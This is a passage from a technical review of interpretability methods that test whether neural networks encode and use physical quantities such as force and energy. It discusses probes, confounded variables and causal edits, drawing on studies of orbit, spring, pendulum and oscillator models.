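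The comparison between 0.91 and 0.05 also varies more than the method. Internò and colleagues report training the probe on 10,000 trajectories, while the fine-tuned network learned from the narrow set. They also report a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, which controls the size of each change to the weights. Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 on this task and got the best results at 0.0002. A rate five times higher could do much of the damage by itself. Retraining only the last layer left every earlier block intact but still gave a correlation of only 0.65, so something besides erasure must account for part of the gap. A fairer test would fit a probe to the frozen network and fine-tune the network on the same examples, once with narrow data and once with broad data.

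Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their paper contains part of one. They wrote that their method avoids the argument over how complex a probe should be by asking "how a model *learns*, rather than what's encoded in its fixed representations". On this view, a successful frozen probe doesn't contradict their result, because a network can encode the force without using it to learn a new task. Their broader conclusion, that the network has not learned Newtonian mechanics, is harder to defend on these grounds, because the fine-tuned copies' behaviour depends on the new data and the learning rate as well as on the original network.

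### Why accurate orbits already contain the force

The frozen probe's success has a simpler explanation than an internal law of gravitation. Write x(t) for one coordinate of the planet, v for its velocity and a for its acceleration in that direction. Over a short time step Δt,

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + vΔt + aΔt²/2
x(t − Δt) ≈ x(t) − vΔt + aΔt²/2

Adding the two lines cancels the velocity, and rearranging gives

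a ≈ [x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)]/Δt²

The expression in square brackets is called the second difference of the positions. The terms left out of the two lines cause an error in a that shrinks with the square of Δt.

Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 on a circle of radius 1. When x = 1, its true acceleration along x is −1. With a time step of 0.1, its x-coordinate is cos 0.1 = 0.9950042 both one step earlier and one step later. The second difference is 2 × 0.9950042 − 2 = −0.0099917, and dividing by the square of the time step, 0.01, gives an estimated acceleration of −0.9992.

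As with the spring, a network that predicts accurately must represent the next position in some form by its last layer. If it also keeps the present and previous positions in linear form, a linear probe can compute the acceleration from the three with weights of 1, −2 and 1, divided by Δt². This works however the network made its prediction, whether it calculated a gravitational force or fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, which doesn't require Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe recovered force with an R² of about 0.9 from orbit transformers that seemed to work by fitting ellipses. Decoding the force therefore can't show whether a network uses Newton's law or fits a curve.

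The argument requires very accurate predictions. Suppose a network predicts that a body on the same circle will continue in a straight line. It predicts x = 1.005 where the true value is 0.995, an error of only 1% of the orbit's radius, yet the second difference of its positions is zero. A successful probe can therefore rule out a predictor this crude.

It also covers only the components of the force. The force's magnitude is the square root of the sum of their squares, which a linear probe can't compute. Internò and colleagues describe their target as the force vector, but they use magnitudes in some analyses, including the search for formulas. If a linear probe recovers the magnitude over a wide range of orbits, the network has done some further computation, but an ellipse-fitting network that computes the distance to the star could do that computation too.

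### Planetary mass, bins and long time steps

Positions reveal acceleration, but the force also depends on the planet's mass. In the original simulations, a heavy planet and a light one that start in the same place at the same speed follow almost exactly the same path. Vafa and colleagues drew the planets' masses from a range spanning a factor of 10,000. No network could determine the force's magnitude from the path alone, and training on next positions did not reward storing the mass. The oracle, by contrast, received the mass as part of the true state.

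The same paper describes a similar effect in networks trained on the board game Othello. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned such a network to output the board, it often placed pieces wrongly, but the resulting board still had exactly the right legal next moves. They suggest that networks merge states that require the same predictions. Two planets of different mass on the same orbit are an extreme example, since their future positions are all the same.

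Missing mass can't explain all the failures. For the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which cancels the planet's mass. For the force magnitudes, they added two labelled moments from every test system to the training data, so the network could in principle infer the mass. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. It did no better, and symbolic regression on its outputs gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

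Internò and colleagues' frozen probe could not have reached an average error of 24.5% if its targets had included planetary masses that varied this widely and left no trace in the path. The probe was therefore probably predicting a scaled force, which is in effect the acceleration that the second difference gives.

Rounding positions to bins makes the second difference less reliable. Each bin is about 0.014 AU wide. In one week, the Sun's pull contributes about 0.0145 AU, or roughly one bin, to the second difference of the Earth's positions, while rounding the three positions can add an error of up to two bins. For Neptune, the weekly contribution is about a thousandth of a bin, so three rounded positions are useless and a network has to combine many past positions to locate the planet more precisely. This may be why the linear probe on raw input did so badly. With exact positions and short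 steps, it could have computed the force, one step late, from the second difference of the last three positions. The gain from 0.45 to 0.91 may therefore come largely from smoothing out the rounding, which fitting an ellipse would also do.

Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues released, which stores a learned vector for each coordinate bin. A linear probe recovered the bin's coordinate from this vector with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on distance and distance depends on coordinates. That conclusion goes too far, because these vectors are only the network's input, and its accurate predictions show that later layers can compute positions much more precisely.

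Long time steps weaken the second-difference argument in a different way. Over six months, the Earth travels half an orbit. On the unit circle, successive positions are −1, 1 and −1, the second difference is −4, and the time step is π, so the estimated acceleration is −4/π², or about −0.41 instead of −1. A probe that recovered the force as accurately from six-month steps as from weekly ones would be better evidence that the network computes something like the force.

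### An edit that neither team made

Both findings could be true of the same network. If a network fits ellipses and predicts the next position very accurately, a linear probe trained on thousands of examples can find the acceleration in its hidden states. Fine-tuning the network on a few labelled forces can still go wrong, because nothing in its earlier training favours the second difference of the positions over the many other functions that fit those labels. The inductive bias probe measures how readily the network adapts to a new task in the way Newtonian physics would suggest, while the linear probe on the frozen network measures whether the force can be decoded linearly from its hidden states.

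An intervention could show whether the network uses the force. If it does, then on the unit circle with a time step of 0.1, doubling the acceleration from −1 to −2 without changing the current and previous positions should move the predicted x from 0.995 to 0.985. The edit would have to come before the layer where the network forms its prediction. After that layer, the direction the probe reads may include the predicted position, in which case changing it would also move the output of an ellipse-fitting network.

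## Quantities that vary together, and data that separate them

A probe trained to recover energy can get a high score by reading another quantity, such as amplitude, if the two vary together in the data. Two quantities are confounded in a dataset when knowing one helps predict the other. If amplitude and energy have a correlation of 0.9, a linear probe that reads only amplitude gets an R² of 0.81 for energy, because the R² of a straight-line fit is the square of the correlation. Restricting the probe doesn't prevent this, since amplitude is no harder to read than energy.

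Confounding can come from the sampling. If an experimenter chooses stiff springs with wide swings and soft springs with narrow ones, stiffness and amplitude will be correlated, and a different choice of springs would remove the correlation. Physical laws can also cause confounding. A spring's energy E, its mass m and its top speed v always satisfy E = mv²/2, so no dataset can contain two springs with the same mass and top speed but different energies. The two causes often act together. When a law relates three quantities and the sampling fixes one, each of the other two determines the other, as energy and top speed do if every spring has the same mass.

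### Springs with the same energy

A mass m on a spring of stiffness k, oscillating with amplitude A, has energy E = kA²/2 and top speed v = A√(k/m). If m = k = 1 throughout the data, then E = A²/2 and v = A. Amplitude, top speed and energy determine one another, so no probe result on these data can show which of them a network encodes. Varying m and k independently across the data makes it possible to distinguish them.

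| m | k | A | Energy | Top speed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2π |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | π |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2π |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2π |

Varying the stiffness separates energy from amplitude. The springs (m, k, A) = (1, 1, 2) and (1, 4, 1) both have energy 2, but the first swings twice as far. They also have the same top speed, because mass and energy together determine it. Separating energy from top speed therefore requires varying the mass. The spring (4, 4, 1) also has energy 2, but its top speed is 1 instead of 2.

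When the mass varies, two springs can move in exactly the same way but have different energies. The spring (4, 4, 1), for example, has four times the mass, stiffness and energy of (1, 1, 1). A network that receives only positions cannot tell them apart, so no probe could recover the difference in energy from its hidden states. The experimenter has to give the network the mass as an input, or let the masses collide or pull on each other so that their ratio can be inferred from the motion.

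### Circular orbits

The same problem arises with orbits. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M has speed √(GM/r), period 2π√(r³/GM), and energy −GM/(2r) per unit of its own mass, where G is the gravitational constant. If every star has the same mass, any one of radius, speed, period and energy determines the other three.

Varying the star's mass separates some of these quantities. With GM = 1 and r = 1, the speed is 1, the energy −0.5 and the period 2π. With GM = 4 and r = 4, the speed and energy are unchanged, but the period is 8π. Speed still determines energy whatever the star's mass, because the energy per unit mass in a circular orbit is always minus half the square of the speed.

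That tie comes from the choice of circular orbits. Suppose GM = 1 and a planet at distance 1 from its star moves sideways at speed 1.2. Its orbit is an ellipse with energy 1.2²/2 − 1 = −0.28. A planet on a circular orbit of radius 0.694 around the same star has the same speed but an energy of −0.72. Even on ellipses, energy still determines the period if all the stars have the same mass, because both depend only on the length of the ellipse's long axis. Separating energy from period therefore requires stars of different masses.

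Internò and colleagues fine-tuned their orbit network on narrow data that had a fault of this kind. The data included only one star mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on distance.

### Independent sampling

The obvious remedy is to draw each physical parameter independently. This removes correlations among the parameters themselves, but not among quantities computed from them. Suppose an experimenter draws m, k and A independently, with the logarithm of each spread evenly over a range of the same width. Since

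log E = log k + 2 log A − log 2,

the amplitude contributes four times as much to the variance of log E as the stiffness does. A probe that reads only the amplitude therefore gets an R² of 4/5, or 0.8, for log energy, and one that reads only the top speed gets 0.83.

The experimenter can instead draw energy E, amplitude A and top speed v independently, then set stiffness k = 2E/A² and mass m = 2E/v². A probe that reads only amplitude or only top speed then scores zero. But stiffness and mass now correlate with energy, and either one alone gives an R² of 0.2 for log energy. The experimenter can't make all four quantities independent of energy at once, and the best choice of which ones to make independent depends on which alternative explanation is most plausible for the network.

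In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PokeWorld, a simulated environment in which a robot finger pushes an object across a flat arena. Each episode draws the object's mass, drag and contact stiffness independently, and none of them changes how the object looks. With the usual drag force, proportional to speed alone, a heavy object would slow down more gradually than a light one. Tan and colleagues made the force proportional to mass as well, so a gliding object's speed falls as e^(−γt) whatever its mass, where γ is the drag.

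They trained small networks of about five million weights to predict what would happen next, then fitted linear probes for the three parameters. One network received camera frames, the finger's position and touch readings, but was not trained to predict touch. Its probes had an R² of −0.01 for the logarithm of stiffness and 0.21 for that of mass. When training also required the network to predict touch and finger position, the R² for stiffness rose to 0.50. Stiffness barely changes an object's motion, so a network can predict images well without it. The −0.01 is credible because the parameters were drawn independently. If heavy objects had always been stiff, the same probe could have scored about 0.21 for stiffness by reading the mass.

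Tan and colleagues also checked whether each parameter was recoverable at all, by training a separate network to estimate it directly from the sensor readings. This network recovered drag with an R² of only 0.41 during contact, but almost exactly when the object was gliding freely. A low probe score for drag during contact may therefore reflect the data as well as the probed network. Such a check would also identify the spring dataset in which varying the mass makes energy unrecoverable.

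### Matched pairs and regression with covariates

The two examples in a matched pair differ in one quantity but agree in others that might explain the probe's success. The springs (1, 1, 2) and (1, 4, 1), written as (mass, stiffness, amplitude), have the same energy but different amplitudes, so a probe that reads energy should give the same output for both. The springs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) have the same amplitude but energies of 0.5 and 2, so the probe's output should quadruple from the first to the second. A probe that reads amplitude fails both tests, but one that reads the square of the top speed passes both. Only a pair with different masses, such as (1, 1, 2) and (4, 4, 1), can distinguish that probe from one that reads energy.

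Tan and colleagues illustrate PokeWorld with pairs of episodes that have the same starting state and the same finger movements but differ in one parameter. To measure how forecasts depend on a parameter, they used regression over many episodes instead. They fitted a straight-line relation between the parameter and the network's forecast, with the starting state and the other two parameters as covariates, meaning that the regression also accounts for their effects. They did the same for the true outcome and divided one slope by the other:

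S = (slope of the forecast) / (slope of the true outcome)

A value of 1 means that the forecast changes with the parameter as the physics requires, and 0 means that it ignores the parameter.

The results are further evidence that a quantity can be decodable and still be used wrongly. One network received and predicted all the sensor readings. Its forecasts of how far an object would glide had a slope ratio of 1.04 for drag, although a linear probe recovered drag much less well than the sensor readings allowed. Another network was trained on extra targets that made the physical parameters easier to decode. A linear probe recovered drag from it almost perfectly on the same glides, but the network predicted that objects with more drag would travel further.

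This slope ratio comes from comparing episodes, not from editing a hidden state, so it can show that forecasts vary correctly with drag but not which part of the hidden state is responsible. A network could forecast correctly by extending the slowdown in its recent inputs, without a separate value for drag.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) uses synthetic videos of a toy ball whose velocity and acceleration the experimenters set precisely.

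### New combinations and reversed correlations

An experimenter can also leave some combinations of parameters out of the probe's training data. Suppose the probe trains on springs with (k, A) = (1, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 1), all of mass 1, with energies 0.5, 2 and 2. The test spring is (4, 2), with energy 8. Nothing in the training data would lead a probe that reads only amplitude to predict 8. A probe that adds separate contributions from stiffness and amplitude predicts 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.5. A probe that reads an energy value stored in the network can predict 8. A failure is harder to interpret, because 8 is also outside the range of energies in the training data.

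Testing a probe on more extreme values of a parameter doesn't necessarily remove the confounding. Suppose k = 1 throughout, and a probe for energy is trained on amplitudes between 1 and 2 and tested on amplitudes between 3 and 4. E = A²/2 holds in both sets, so a probe that reads the squared amplitude still passes. For orbits, Internò and colleagues list the central star's mass, the gravitational constant and the planet's initial velocity among the settings that an out-of-distribution test can change. Changing the mass or the constant alters the relation between distance and acceleration, so it tests whether a probe for force is reading only distance. Changing the initial velocity doesn't alter that relation, so it doesn't provide this test.

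Reversing the correlation between amplitude and energy in the test data gives a sharper test than removing it. Suppose the probe trains on springs with k = 1, where energy rises with amplitude, and is tested on (k, A) = (8, 1) and (1, 2), which have energies 4 and 2. A probe that reads amplitude predicts 0.5 and 2, which puts the two springs in the wrong order and gives an R² of −5.1. If amplitude and energy were uncorrelated in the test data, the same probe's predictions would show no relation to energy, and the experimenter could not tell it from a probe that had learned nothing.

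For these tests, the network must have trained on a wide variety of springs, and only the probe's data should contain the correlation. If the network has never trained on a spring of stiffness 8, its hidden states for that spring may be meaningless, and we can't infer what the probe reads from its failure on that spring.

### Removing what other quantities explain

When the data already exist, an experimenter can try to remove the confound in the analysis. The simplest method is to predict energy from the known quantity, subtract the prediction, and train the probe on what remains. This works only if the prediction has the right form. For springs with m = k = 1 and amplitudes spread evenly between 0 and 2, a straight-line fit on amplitude explains 94% of the variation in energy. The remaining 6% still depends entirely on amplitude, because a straight line can't fully capture E = A²/2. If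 a hidden state stored A and A², a linear probe could recover this remainder perfectly, and the result would look like evidence that the network encodes energy in addition to amplitude.

The two-probe comparison in *Conditional probing* has the same difficulty if its probes are linear. Correcting for what the word vectors already provide can still change a conclusion, however. In ELMo, information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second under the usual comparison, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 after the correction.

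For springs, the known quantities could be amplitude and top speed. Any gain from the hidden state would then have to come from something else, such as the mass. If the known quantities include both stiffness and amplitude, they determine the energy, because E = kA²/2. A probe that can combine them correctly then gains nothing from the hidden state of any network, including one that computes its predictions from energy, so a null result is not evidence about the network.

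*Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts the hidden state from several properties at once, the reverse of the usual direction, to estimate how much each contributes. The paper acknowledges that this method is still observational. The method also needs properties that vary separately. If the list contains log E, log k and log A, a linear regression cannot separate their contributions, because log E is exactly log k plus twice log A, minus a constant.

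### Changing the law as a control

Some confounding can't be removed without a different physical system. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained a video-prediction network called DreamerV3 on a frictionless pendulum of fixed mass and length. The method then searched the network's hidden states for a quantity that stays constant along each motion and differs between motions. It scored each candidate, a polynomial in 12 numbers taken from the hidden state, by the ratio

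(average variance within a motion) / (total variance)

which is 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity. The search used no energy labels. In three trained networks, the quantity it found had a correlation with energy of between 0.967 and 0.975.

A pendulum of this kind has essentially one conserved quantity. Anything that stays constant along a motion, including the top speed, is a function of the energy. A search for a conserved quantity will therefore find something related to energy in almost any hidden state that retains the angle and speed. Six untrained networks gave correlations between 0.170 and 0.908, and four exceeded the 0.7 threshold that Bao had carried over from earlier work.

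As a control, Bao trained three more networks on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy and has no such conserved quantity. Very strong friction would have brought every motion to the same resting point, where many quantities look constant for trivial reasons. Before training, Bao therefore chose a level of friction that removes 17% of the energy per period but leaves the late motions reasonably varied. On held-out motions, the best candidate's ratio was between 0.983 and 0.994 with friction, compared with 0.0027 to 0.0121 without it.

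This is good evidence that the search doesn't find conserved quantities where none exist. But it doesn't separate energy from top speed in the frictionless networks, because every pendulum there had the same mass and length. Varying the length, which is visible in a video, would separate them.

### Energy in a language model's forecasts

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of energy in Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, without training it on physics specifically. They gave the model the positions of masses joined by springs, written out as text, and asked it to continue the series. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The main system had three masses in a line, and they also tested systems of two and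 four. The prompt contained between 32 and 512 past time steps. At each of the next 32 steps, the model received the true positions of two masses and generated the position of the third.

Forecasts improved with longer prompts. Song and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before the model wrote each position, and calculated how strongly each of its 5,120 units correlated with energy and other physical quantities. The strongest correlations with energy also grew with prompt length. In the first version of the study, these correlations were weak in the earliest layers, rose sharply towards the middle of the network, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

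Energy stays constant along each trajectory, so 20 trajectories of 32 steps supply 640 hidden states but only 20 independent values of energy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that hidden states have so many dimensions that probes are likely to find spurious correlations. If each of 5,120 independent units took a random value on each trajectory and held it for all 32 steps, the best unit would typically have a correlation of about 0.75 with the 20 energies, and the thirtieth best about 0.6. These figures would be lower for real units, which vary along a trajectory and resemble one another.

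Song and colleagues compared the energy correlations with those for random values on the same scale. The comparison is fair only if each trajectory has a single random value, just as it has a single energy. If the random value changed at every step, the best correlation expected by chance would be only about 0.15. Chance also doesn't readily explain why the correlations grow with prompt length, unless a longer prompt makes the units vary less along each trajectory.

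Confounding is a more serious problem. The first version of the study drew the masses, stiffnesses and natural lengths of the springs at random, but the prompt contained only series describing the motion, such as positions or velocities. Multiplying every mass and stiffness by four quadruples the energy but leaves the motion unchanged, so the prompt can't determine the energy. That version also rescaled each series by its own range before converting it to text, which removes most of the information about amplitude. The revised version follows the same published procedure for converting numbers to text.

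The prompt still shows how quickly the masses oscillate. Stiffer springs oscillate faster and, for a given amplitude, store more energy, so a unit that tracks frequency could correlate with energy. This confounding would be stronger if Song and colleagues calculated the energies from the rescaled positions, because rescaling makes the amplitudes nearly equal. A longer prompt also allows a better estimate of frequency, which could explain why the correlations grow.

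The first version also checked whether features that correlated with total energy correlated with its two parts, kinetic and potential energy. For the springs they did, even with short prompts. For a system of coupled pendulums, the correlation with kinetic energy was no better than a random baseline until the prompts were longer. This check can't separate energy from its confounds. Over a full swing of a single spring, kinetic and potential energy each average half the total, so a unit that tracks amplitude would correlate with all three.

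### What displacement and attribution add

Song and colleagues next asked whether the energy-correlated units affect the forecast. For each unit, they calculated a gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the unit would alter the log-probability of the forecast's digits. They multiplied the gradient by the unit's value to get its attribution. For example, a unit with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 has an attribution of 0.6, so shrinking it by 1% lowers the log-probability by about 0.006.

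Song and colleagues ranked the units by their correlation with energy, grouped neighbours in the ranking, and compared each group's average correlation with the size of its attribution. Groups with stronger energy correlations tended to have larger attributions. The same analysis for displacement, the position of the third mass, showed no such pattern. They conclude that the energy signal is probably not just numerical information copied from the prompt.

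The comparison supports that limited conclusion, but displacement changes at every step, while energy is fixed for the whole trajectory. Frequency and amplitude are also fixed, so a unit that tracks either of them would differ from displacement in the same way that an energy unit does. A better comparison would repeat the analysis for frequency, amplitude, and a random number assigned once to each trajectory.

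Attribution is stronger evidence of use than a correlation. In network A from the spring example, which stores energy but gives it no weight in the prediction, the stored energy would have an attribution of exactly zero. A non-zero attribution shows that the output is sensitive to a unit, but not that this is because the unit carries energy. The analysis also discards the sign of the attribution and measures a change in the log-probability of digits, so it can't show whether a higher encoded energy would produce a wider or faster swing.

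The first version of the study tried a more direct test, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites hidden states as sums of a few learned features, and removing the features that correlated most with energy. Forecasts became worse at every prompt length tested for the springs, but mainly at longer ones for the pendulums. Song and colleagues concluded that the features were necessary for good forecasts. However, they measured the damage against the unedited model, and removing other influential features might do as much harm. The revised version mainly analyses the original hidden states, partly because small errors in an autoencoder's reconstruction can change the digits that the model writes.

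Matched prompts could separate the explanations more cleanly. The springs (1, 1, 2) and (1, 4, 1) have the same energy but different amplitudes and periods. If all the masses were equal and both springs' positions appeared on a common scale, a unit that tracks energy would have the same value for both, while one that tracks amplitude or frequency would not. A unit with equal values could still be tracking top speed, which is also the same for both springs. To show that the model uses whatever the unit encodes, the experimenter would then have to replace the unit's value with one from another motion, as Liao and Cao do in their dynamics models, and check how the forecast changes.

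## What it takes to show that a variable is used

An experimenter can test whether a network uses a variable by editing the variable's encoded value. Some ways of editing it support stronger claims than others.

### Ablation, interchange and steering

Let h be the hidden state and v a unit vector along which a probe decodes energy. Then v · h is the encoded energy, up to scale and offset.

Ablation removes that component:

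h′ = h − (v · h)v

The experimenter can remove several directions at once by subtracting the part of h that lies in the subspace they span. If predictions get worse, the later layers used something in that subspace. In network B, which predicts from energy and an angle, setting the energy to zero makes it predict a spring at rest, whatever the input. In network A, which stores the energy but doesn't use it, the same edit changes nothing. An ablation doesn't show how the later layers used the component. It can also leave predictions unchanged because the network holds a second copy of the value elsewhere.

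An interchange replaces the component with the one from another input, called the donor. If the donor's hidden state is d,

h′ = h + (v · d − v · h)v

The donor supplies a definite value, so the experimenter can work out what the network should predict after the edit. If predictions follow the donor's energy across many pairs of inputs, the encoded value controls the output, which an ablation cannot show.

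Steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, at a strength α that the experimenter chooses:

h′ = h + αv

A change in the output shows only that the direction can affect the prediction. Suppose v points almost entirely along network A's unused energy value but tilts slightly towards its momentum value. With a large enough α, the tilt will change the predicted motion even though the energy value still has no effect.

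### Matching the law in size as well as sign

A physical law can be written as g(X, I), where I is the variable being tested and X is everything else the prediction depends on. If a network uses I, then changing the encoded value from I to I′ should change its prediction from g(X, I) to g(X, I′). Researchers can calculate g(X, I′) from the law and compare it with the network's new prediction, which is an advantage over most research on language models.

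In the spring example, raising the encoded energy from 0.5 to 2 should change the prediction from (0.8, −0.6) to (1.6, −1.2), as it did in network B. Suppose the network instead holds two copies of the energy and uses their average, and the edit changes only one of them. The average is then 1.25 and the prediction is about (1.26, −0.95), so the swing grows by too little. If the experimenter repeats the edit with other target energies, the intended and obtained energies will have a correlation of exactly 1, because each edit produces half the intended change. The experimenter can detect the shortfall only by comparing the sizes of the intended and obtained changes. Liao and Cao, who run interchanges on dynamics models, use a score called the transfer correlation.

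The edit also has to work at different points in the oscillation. In a network whose output layer is linear, steering the last hidden state with a fixed vector shifts every prediction by the same amount. A shift that turns (0.8, −0.6) into (1.6, −1.2) quadruples the spring's energy, but the same shift turns (−0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0), which leaves the spring at rest with no energy. An experimenter who tried only the first state would wrongly conclude that the direction sets the energy.

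If an edit changes one quantity but not others that depend on it, the result may describe a spring that cannot exist, and even a correct law can be hard to apply to such a spring.

### Controls

Large edits disturb a network even when they are unrelated to the variable under study. For steering, the simplest control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same strength. If random vectors change the predicted energy as much as the probe's vector does, the effect isn't specific to the probe's direction.

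Ablating a random direction can be a misleading control for ablating the direction a probe finds. Hidden states usually vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along most others. A random direction overlaps slightly with all of them, but a probe for energy may find a direction along which the hidden states hardly vary. Ablating that direction then removes less of the hidden state than ablating a random one. A fairer control is to ablate a subspace that has as many dimensions as the probe's and in which the hidden states vary by the same amount.

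As a further control, the experimenter fits a new probe to shuffled energy labels and makes the same edit along the direction it finds. This tests the search for a direction as well as the edit. It matters most when the search selects for directions that change the output, because such a search may succeed whatever the labels are.

### Correct variables that the network did not read

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to identify which open bracket came last. Probes could also partly recover the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets. Removing a two-dimensional subspace that a probe had found for distance did not reduce accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by about 20 percentage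 points. With eight dimensions, the reductions were 1.5 points for the distance subspace and 48.5 for random ones. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket's position to its matching open bracket reduced accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4.

The result for the attention link is convincing, but the evidence that depth and distance are unused is weaker. The accuracy score covered only closing brackets far from their partners. Depth matters elsewhere, because the next symbol must be a closing bracket at the maximum depth, and the score would not register a mistake about that. Sharma and colleagues also removed the distance directions only from the numbers that determine attention, and attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 or more, from about 0.98. They report no random baseline for that edit, but the drop suggests that an earlier step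 may use information that is harmless to remove later.

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) used interchanges on transformers that received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to give the digit at that position. For example, 75 in base 8 is 113, so the digit at position 0 is 3. The textbook calculation divides N by Bᴰ, drops the fraction and takes the remainder after division by B. At the place in the network that held D, linear probes recovered the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that place with what they would have read for a donor prompt. The answer never changed when the donor differed only in N or only in B, but when it differed in D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading the digit position there, and the quotient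 had no effect through that route.

Several of these quantities were already easy to decode before training. Darade and Thorat also acknowledge that the network might still do the textbook calculation later, at the output positions, which they did not analyze.

A poor probe score can be misleading too. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), Huang and Chang studied a vision network that counts objects. They took one object's middle-layer state from an image of two objects and substituted it when the network processed an image of that object alone. The count changed from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the count poorly from such states. In the last layers, probes on object states were over 90% accurate, but exchanging those states had no effect. Each exchange replaced the object's whole hidden state, so it doesn't show which information in the state changed the count.

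### Four criteria, tested on y = wx

In 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues proposed a set of criteria for deciding whether a transformer uses a particular method to predict an oscillator. They considered methods that compute some intermediate quantity I on the way to the answer, and gave four criteria:

1. If the network uses the method, its hidden states should encode I.
2. If it uses the method, it should perform better when it encodes I better.
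3. If and only if it uses the method, I should explain almost all of the variance of some hidden state.
4. If and only if it uses the method, an edit that changes I to I′ should change the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′).

They describe the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. But the third involves no intervention, so it is also correlational.

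They developed the criteria on the 25 small transformers that continued sequences of pairs with y = wx. For the third criterion, they fitted a reverse probe, which predicts the hidden state from the variable instead of the other way round:

h ≈ aw + bw² + c

Here a, b and c are vectors. In many of the models, w and w² explained much of the variance of a hidden state. The test for the fourth criterion used the reverse probe to write w′ = 0.5 into the hidden state, then calculated the weight implied by the output, ŷ/x.

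The edit worked fully in 4 of the 25 models, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. In two of the partial cases, the implied weights clustered around both 0.5 and −0.5. Those networks had stored the square of w, which is the same for both values, so the mixed result is expected under the physical standard.

The 16 failures have no single explanation. Many of the smaller models did not encode w. Others may have encoded it but predicted y in some other way, or may have used w from a place the edit didn't reach. A transformer's later layers can read hidden states at earlier positions in the sequence, where w may still have had its old value.

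### Three ways to predict an oscillator

Kantamneni and colleagues then trained another 25 transformers on oscillators. With position x and velocity v, an oscillator obeys

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −ω₀²x − 2γv

where ω₀ sets the frequency and γ the friction. If z stands for the pair (x, v), the two equations become dz/dt = Az, where A is a 2 × 2 table of numbers, or matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ). Each motion had its own frequency and its own time step Δt, and the networks had to infer both from the earlier points.

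They considered three numerical methods. A linear multistep method adds up several recent states and their rates of change with fixed weights, and its intermediate is AΔt. A Taylor expansion uses a series,

zₙ₊₁ = [1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …]zₙ

and they took (AΔt)³ as its intermediate. The third method uses the sum of the whole infinite series, the matrix exponential e^(AΔt), which moves the state forward exactly. Without friction, its rows are

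(cos θ, sin θ/ω₀) and (−ω₀ sin θ, cos θ), with θ = ω₀Δt

which, for ω₀ = 1, is the exact rule for the spring.

The methods differ most when time steps are long. An oscillator with ω₀ = 1 that starts at x = 0.6 and v = 0.8 reaches (x, v) = (0.8, −0.6) after a quarter of an oscillation, while the Taylor series cut off after its cubic term gives (0.60, −0.74). After a full oscillation, the exact result is (0.6, 0.8) again, but the short series gives (−39.3, 6.0). The training data for the frictionless case included steps of up to a full oscillation, so a network that predicted them accurately could not have been using a short Taylor series.

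The following table summarises their results. The first number is for oscillators without friction, and the second is for underdamped ones, which have friction but still oscillate.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How well probes recover the intermediate (best R²) | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| 2. Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
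| 3. Share of hidden-state variance explained (best) | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| 4. Share of models that beat guessing after the edit | 0.44 / none given | 0.44 / none given | 0.72 / none given |

For the fourth row, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced an entire hidden state with the output of a reverse probe given only the correct intermediate. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still predicted better than guessing the average, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. The matrix exponential's errors were also about ten times smaller.

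They then changed the time step or the frequency, recalculated the intermediate, generated a new hidden state from it, and checked whether the prediction matched an oscillator with the new value. Edits through the matrix exponential again had the smallest errors for both parameters, even in the model whose hidden states were best explained by the other two intermediates. The test is close to the physical standard because it compares the edited prediction with the law at the new value.

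The evidence was much weaker for motion with friction. The three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states, and the linear multistep method did about as well as the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the network may use a method they didn't consider, that motion that dies away needs less precise prediction, or that friction adds more numbers to encode. They also used shorter time steps for motion with friction, which makes approximate methods more accurate.

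Networks trained only on underdamped motion could also predict overdamped motion, which returns to rest without oscillating. The textbook formulas for the two cases look different, so Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses a numerical method common to both. The inference is reasonable, but the result doesn't show which method the network uses.

### Does a successful edit identify the method?

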